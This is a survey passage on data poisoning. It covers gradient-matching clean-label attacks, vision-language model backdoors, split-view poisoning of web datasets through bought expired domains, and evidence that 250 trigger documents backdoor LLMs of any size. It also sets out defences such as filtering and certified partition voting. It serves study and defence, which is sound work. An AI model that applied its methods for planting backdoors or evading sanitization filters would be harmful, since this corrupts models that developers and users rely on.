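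The attacker in these experiments knew the model's parameters. Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, designed poisons that also work on unknown models. But both methods work badly on networks that start from random parameters, succeeding in about 1% of cases on a common CIFAR-10 benchmark. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) cautions that the success of many poisoning attacks depends heavily on how researchers test them.

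### Gradient matching

*MetaPoison* (2020) was the first clean-label attack to succeed against deep networks trained from scratch. It simulates some of the victim's training steps while adjusting the poisons, which takes a lot of computation. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method that needs much less computation.

If the attacker could put the target t into the training set with the wrong label y', the gradient from that one example would teach the network the error. A person checking labels might notice it, so the attacker imitates its gradient with pictures whose labels are correct. Let g_t be the gradient of the loss L(θ, t, y') with respect to the network's parameters θ, and g_p the sum of the poisons' gradients under their own labels. The attack minimises

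1 − (g_t · g_p) / (‖g_t‖ ‖g_p‖),

which is zero when the two gradients point in the same direction. An ordinary training step on the poisons then also moves the network towards the wrong answer for t. The procedure is:

1. Take a clean trained network and keep its parameters fixed.
2. Select training pictures that really belong to class y'.
3. Adjust their pixels, within a limit ε, to reduce the expression above.
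4. Repeat from several random starting points and keep the best set.

The attacker never needs to simulate the victim's training. The attack relies on a weak assumption, that gradients aligned for one fixed set of parameters stay aligned as training changes those parameters, but measurements during training showed that they mostly did.

Many developers randomly shift, crop and flip their training pictures so that the model relies less on exact positions. On CIFAR-10, the attack always succeeded when the victim did not make these changes and succeeded 32.5% of the time when the victim did. Applying the same random changes while computing the poisons raised the second figure to 91.25%.

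The table compares the clean-label results. The last column shows how often the network put the target in the class the attacker wanted.

| Method | Poisoned pictures | Training | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| feature collision | 1 | last layer only, dogs and fish | 100% |
| feature collision with faint copies of the target | 50 | all layers of a pretrained CIFAR-10 network | about 60% |
| gradient matching, ε = 16/255 | 500 (1%) | from scratch, CIFAR-10 | 90% |
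| gradient matching, ε = 8/255 | about 640 (0.05%) | from scratch, ImageNet | 80% |

The gradient-matching figures come from tests on ten targets, with eight newly trained networks for each, and Geiping and colleagues knew the networks' architecture. They also uploaded a poisoned ImageNet to a Google service that trains models without revealing their design. The resulting models ranked the attacker's class first in one of five runs and in the top five in all of them. Computing the ImageNet poisons took less than four hours on one graphics processor, while *MetaPoison* would have needed more than 500 days.

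### Backdoors in vision-language models

Recent attacks target vision-language models, whose text answers can go wrong in more ways than a class label. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) compares attacks with five goals: making a triggered model refuse to answer, insert malicious text, comply with a harmful request, replace one concept with another, or misperceive the picture. The experiments fine-tune the open model LLaVA-1.5 on data that is at most 5% poisoned. Some results need a baseline, because even a model trained without poison had an attack success rate of 35.6% on the test for harmful requests.

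*Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models* (2025) uses as its trigger a concept that natural images already contain, so the attacker no longer has to add a pattern. If the trigger were a bicycle, a person checking the training pictures for strange patches would find only photographs with bicycles. *CBV* (2026) describes a clean-label attack that uses diffusion models, a type of image generator, to make poisoned pictures that look much like clean ones. The attacker knows nothing about the victim's model and only publishes a dataset for others to download.

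Some newer attacks assume that the attacker controls how the model is trained. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) presents two, TrojVLM and VLOOD, which change the training so that triggered answers stay coherent and related to the picture, and therefore do not stand out. VLOOD also works without the original training data. These attacks fit a malicious model supplier better than someone who can only put pictures on the web.

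### Getting poison into web-scale datasets

Most of these experiments assume that the attacker's pictures end up in the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines how that could happen. Large image datasets such as LAION-400M often consist of a list of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the pictures separately. Some addresses belong to domains whose registration has lapsed. Whoever buys such a domain can choose which pictures later users download, even though the dataset's maintainers saw harmless ones. The researchers call this split-view poisoning.

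At 2023 prices, an attacker could control 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 40,000 pictures, by buying domains for at most $60 a year. Researchers bought several domains to count downloads, without serving any pictures. Over six months, they recorded more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned, across ten datasets.

The buyer of a domain cannot change the captions, but can choose domains whose pictures already have captions that suit the attack. To make a model misread a photograph as an apple, the attacker would replace pictures whose captions mention apples. Carlini and colleagues simulated this on their own copy of LAION-400M. With 1,000 replaced pictures, 0.00025% of the dataset, the attack changed how the model classified the chosen photograph 60% of the time. In a second test, the attack made a filter for unsafe images reject a chosen picture more than 90% of the time.

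An attacker can also poison datasets built from periodic copies of a website. Wikipedia's editors usually revert vandalism within minutes, but an attacker who can predict when the copying software will reach a page can add false content just before it does. The copy then keeps that content permanently. Copying pages in random order, or giving moderators time to review an edit before including it, makes this harder.

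A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file, protects against split-view poisoning because any change to the picture changes the code. For the same reason, a hash check also rejects pictures with harmless changes, such as resizing. When the researchers compared LAION-400M with its original release, about 183 million pictures had changed noticeably, and a strict hash check would presumably have discarded them all. A matching hash also shows only that a picture is the one the maintainers collected, not that its content is trustworthy, just as a valid signature on a car's message does not show that the message is true.

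The researchers found no sign that anyone had carried out this attack. In one dataset, a single domain fitted the pattern, and its new owner was serving advertisements. Six of the ten datasets adopted hash checks after the warning, but three large datasets released in 2023 did not provide hashes.

### The number of poisons

A larger dataset does not necessarily protect a model from poisoning. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this on language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, and a successful attack made the model produce gibberish after the phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.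 For the largest models, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training data.

This finding concerns language models and does not establish that a constant number of poisoned examples is enough for image models. The gradient-matching results hint at something similar, since 500 poisoned images worked on CIFAR-10 and about 640 worked on ImageNet, which is 25 times as large. But the two experiments used different networks and perturbation limits, and neither figure is a minimum.

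More clean data makes up for random label errors, because their effect depends on the ratio of wrong labels to correct ones. If the effect of poisoning depends instead on the number of poisoned images, collecting more pictures from the web gives the attacker more places to put them without making the attack harder.

### Filtering out unusual examples

A common defence is to remove unusual-looking examples from the data before training. In Koh, Steinhardt and Liang's *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), the defender discards the most unusual 5% of each class. The paper tests five ways to measure how unusual an example is: distance from the class average, position along the line between the two class averages, distance from the nearest neighbours, fit to the main patterns in the data, and loss under a model trained on all the data.

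These filters stopped every earlier attack the researchers tested, because none of those attacks accounted for filtering. The new attacks got past all five filters. With 3% poisoned data, they raised a spam classifier's error rate from 3% to 24% and a film review classifier's from 12% to 29%.

One of Koh and colleagues' methods is to place the poisons close together. In a set of 1,000 training examples, a filter might remove any example whose fifth-nearest neighbour is unusually far away. This would catch a single error far from the rest of the data, but thirty poisons at almost the same spot each have 29 close neighbours, so the filter keeps them all. Koh and colleagues proved that bunching the poisons need not weaken the attack. For common linear classifiers with two classes, and a fixed filter whose accepted region has no dents or holes, copies of two distinct examples can have the same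 effect as any more varied set of poisons.

Poisoned examples that make up 3% of the data cannot move a class average far, so bunching them together does not defeat a filter based on class averages. The attacker instead searches for the most harmful examples that the filter will accept, much as an adaptive attack on a detector searches for a single harmful picture that the detector will accept.

The experiments used linear models, and the attacker knew the clean training data, the test data and the defender's procedure. The attacks also aimed to raise the overall error, which a developer with trustworthy test data would notice. However, the defender is no better off with deep networks or targeted attacks. Geiping and colleagues found that their poisons were distributed like clean pictures in the victim's feature space, and that filters did little better than guessing.

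Filters catch accidental errors because these occur independently, but an attacker can coordinate poisoned examples so that each one makes the others look normal.

### Training methods for noisy labels

Rolnick and colleagues describe two groups of methods for data with unreliable labels. Some make training less sensitive to wrong labels, and others find the wrong labels and correct or remove them. Both might help against a backdoor that relies on wrong labels, although a trigger that always appears with the same label creates a consistent pattern rather than scattered errors. Clean-label poisons are correctly labelled, so these methods would have no wrong labels to correct.

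One way to find wrong labels is to look for examples that the model fits badly. Koh and colleagues defeated this filter and four others. It fails because poisoned examples can have a low loss under the model they have corrupted. Stronger regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting individual examples too closely, can backfire because it makes the model less able to fit the few poisoned examples and still classify everything else correctly.

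Larger training batches help with random label errors because the errors average out within each batch. Gradient matching is designed to produce poisons whose gradients add up in one direction instead of averaging out.

Differentially private training gives some protection by limiting how much any one example can influence the model and adding noise to the gradients. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the success rate of gradient matching to below 15%, but only when the noise was strong enough to lower ordinary accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

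Randomised smoothing can also be applied to training data. In effect, it flips training labels at random many times, trains a classifier on each version and takes the consensus. Rosenfeld and colleagues used this to guarantee correct answers for at least half of CIFAR-10 test pictures against 175 maliciously changed labels. The guarantee covers label errors chosen by an attacker as well as random ones, but it does not cover altered pictures.

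### Certified voting

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, showed how to guarantee a model's answer whatever the poisoned pictures look like. The defender splits the training data into k separate parts, trains one classifier on each and lets them vote. A fixed rule assigns each picture to a part based only on its own contents, such as the sum of its pixel values, so adding or removing one picture changes only one part and at most one vote.

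Suppose a developer splits a set of traffic sign images into 50 parts and trains one classifier on each. For one picture, 34 classifiers vote "stop sign", 11 vote "speed limit" and 5 vote for other classes. In the worst case, each poisoned example lands in a different part and changes one vote from "stop sign" to "speed limit".

| Poisons inserted | Stop sign | Speed limit | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
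| 0 | 34 | 11 | stop sign |
| 11 | 23 | 22 | stop sign |
| 12 | 22 | 23 | speed limit |

The answer is therefore safe against any 11 insertions or deletions. In general, if the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the system tolerates

(n₁ − n₂) / 2

changes, rounded down. If a tie would go to the runner-up, the defender first subtracts one from the difference, which still gives 11 here. Altering an existing picture counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the altered version may belong to a different part. The guarantee thus covers 5 altered pictures in this example.

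*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided the trigger would not fool the system if none of its training data were poisoned.

The next table shows how many insertions or deletions the system could tolerate while still guaranteeing the correct answer for half of the test pictures.

| Dataset | Parts | Changes tolerated | Accuracy without poison |
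|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 448 | 95.85% |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 509 | 93.36% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 9 | 70.16% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 5 | 55.65% |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 20 | 89.20% |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 4 | 55.90% |

Splitting the training data into more parts means more votes can change without changing the result, but each classifier then learns from fewer pictures. On MNIST, 20 pictures of digits per classifier are enough for a useful vote. On CIFAR-10, even classifiers trained on 1,000 pictures each are individually only 56% accurate, so the votes are often close.

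The CIFAR-10 guarantee covers 9 changes, far too few for the strongest attack described here. Gradient matching altered 500 pictures, which counts as 1,000 changes. The voting system might withstand many more than 9 in practice, because the guarantee is based on the worst case, in which every poison changes a vote in the attacker's favour. The guarantee would cover the insertion of a single poison, which was enough to defeat the network with one retrained layer.

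*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* increases the tolerance by using each piece of data in several classifiers in a planned way. Voting may not improve much beyond that. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), both methods are within a constant factor of the best possible defence if the paper's conjecture is true and the classifiers learn from as few examples as possible.

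Levine and Feizi show how much a defence improves when its classifiers need fewer labelled examples. In a second version of their method, all the classifiers share features learned from the full set of pictures without using labels, and each classifier uses only the labels in its own part of the data. With CIFAR-10 divided into 1,000 parts, this version tolerated 392 changed labels and was 89.02% accurate on clean data. But it assumes that the pictures are unaltered, and a clean-label attack alters the pictures and leaves the labels alone.
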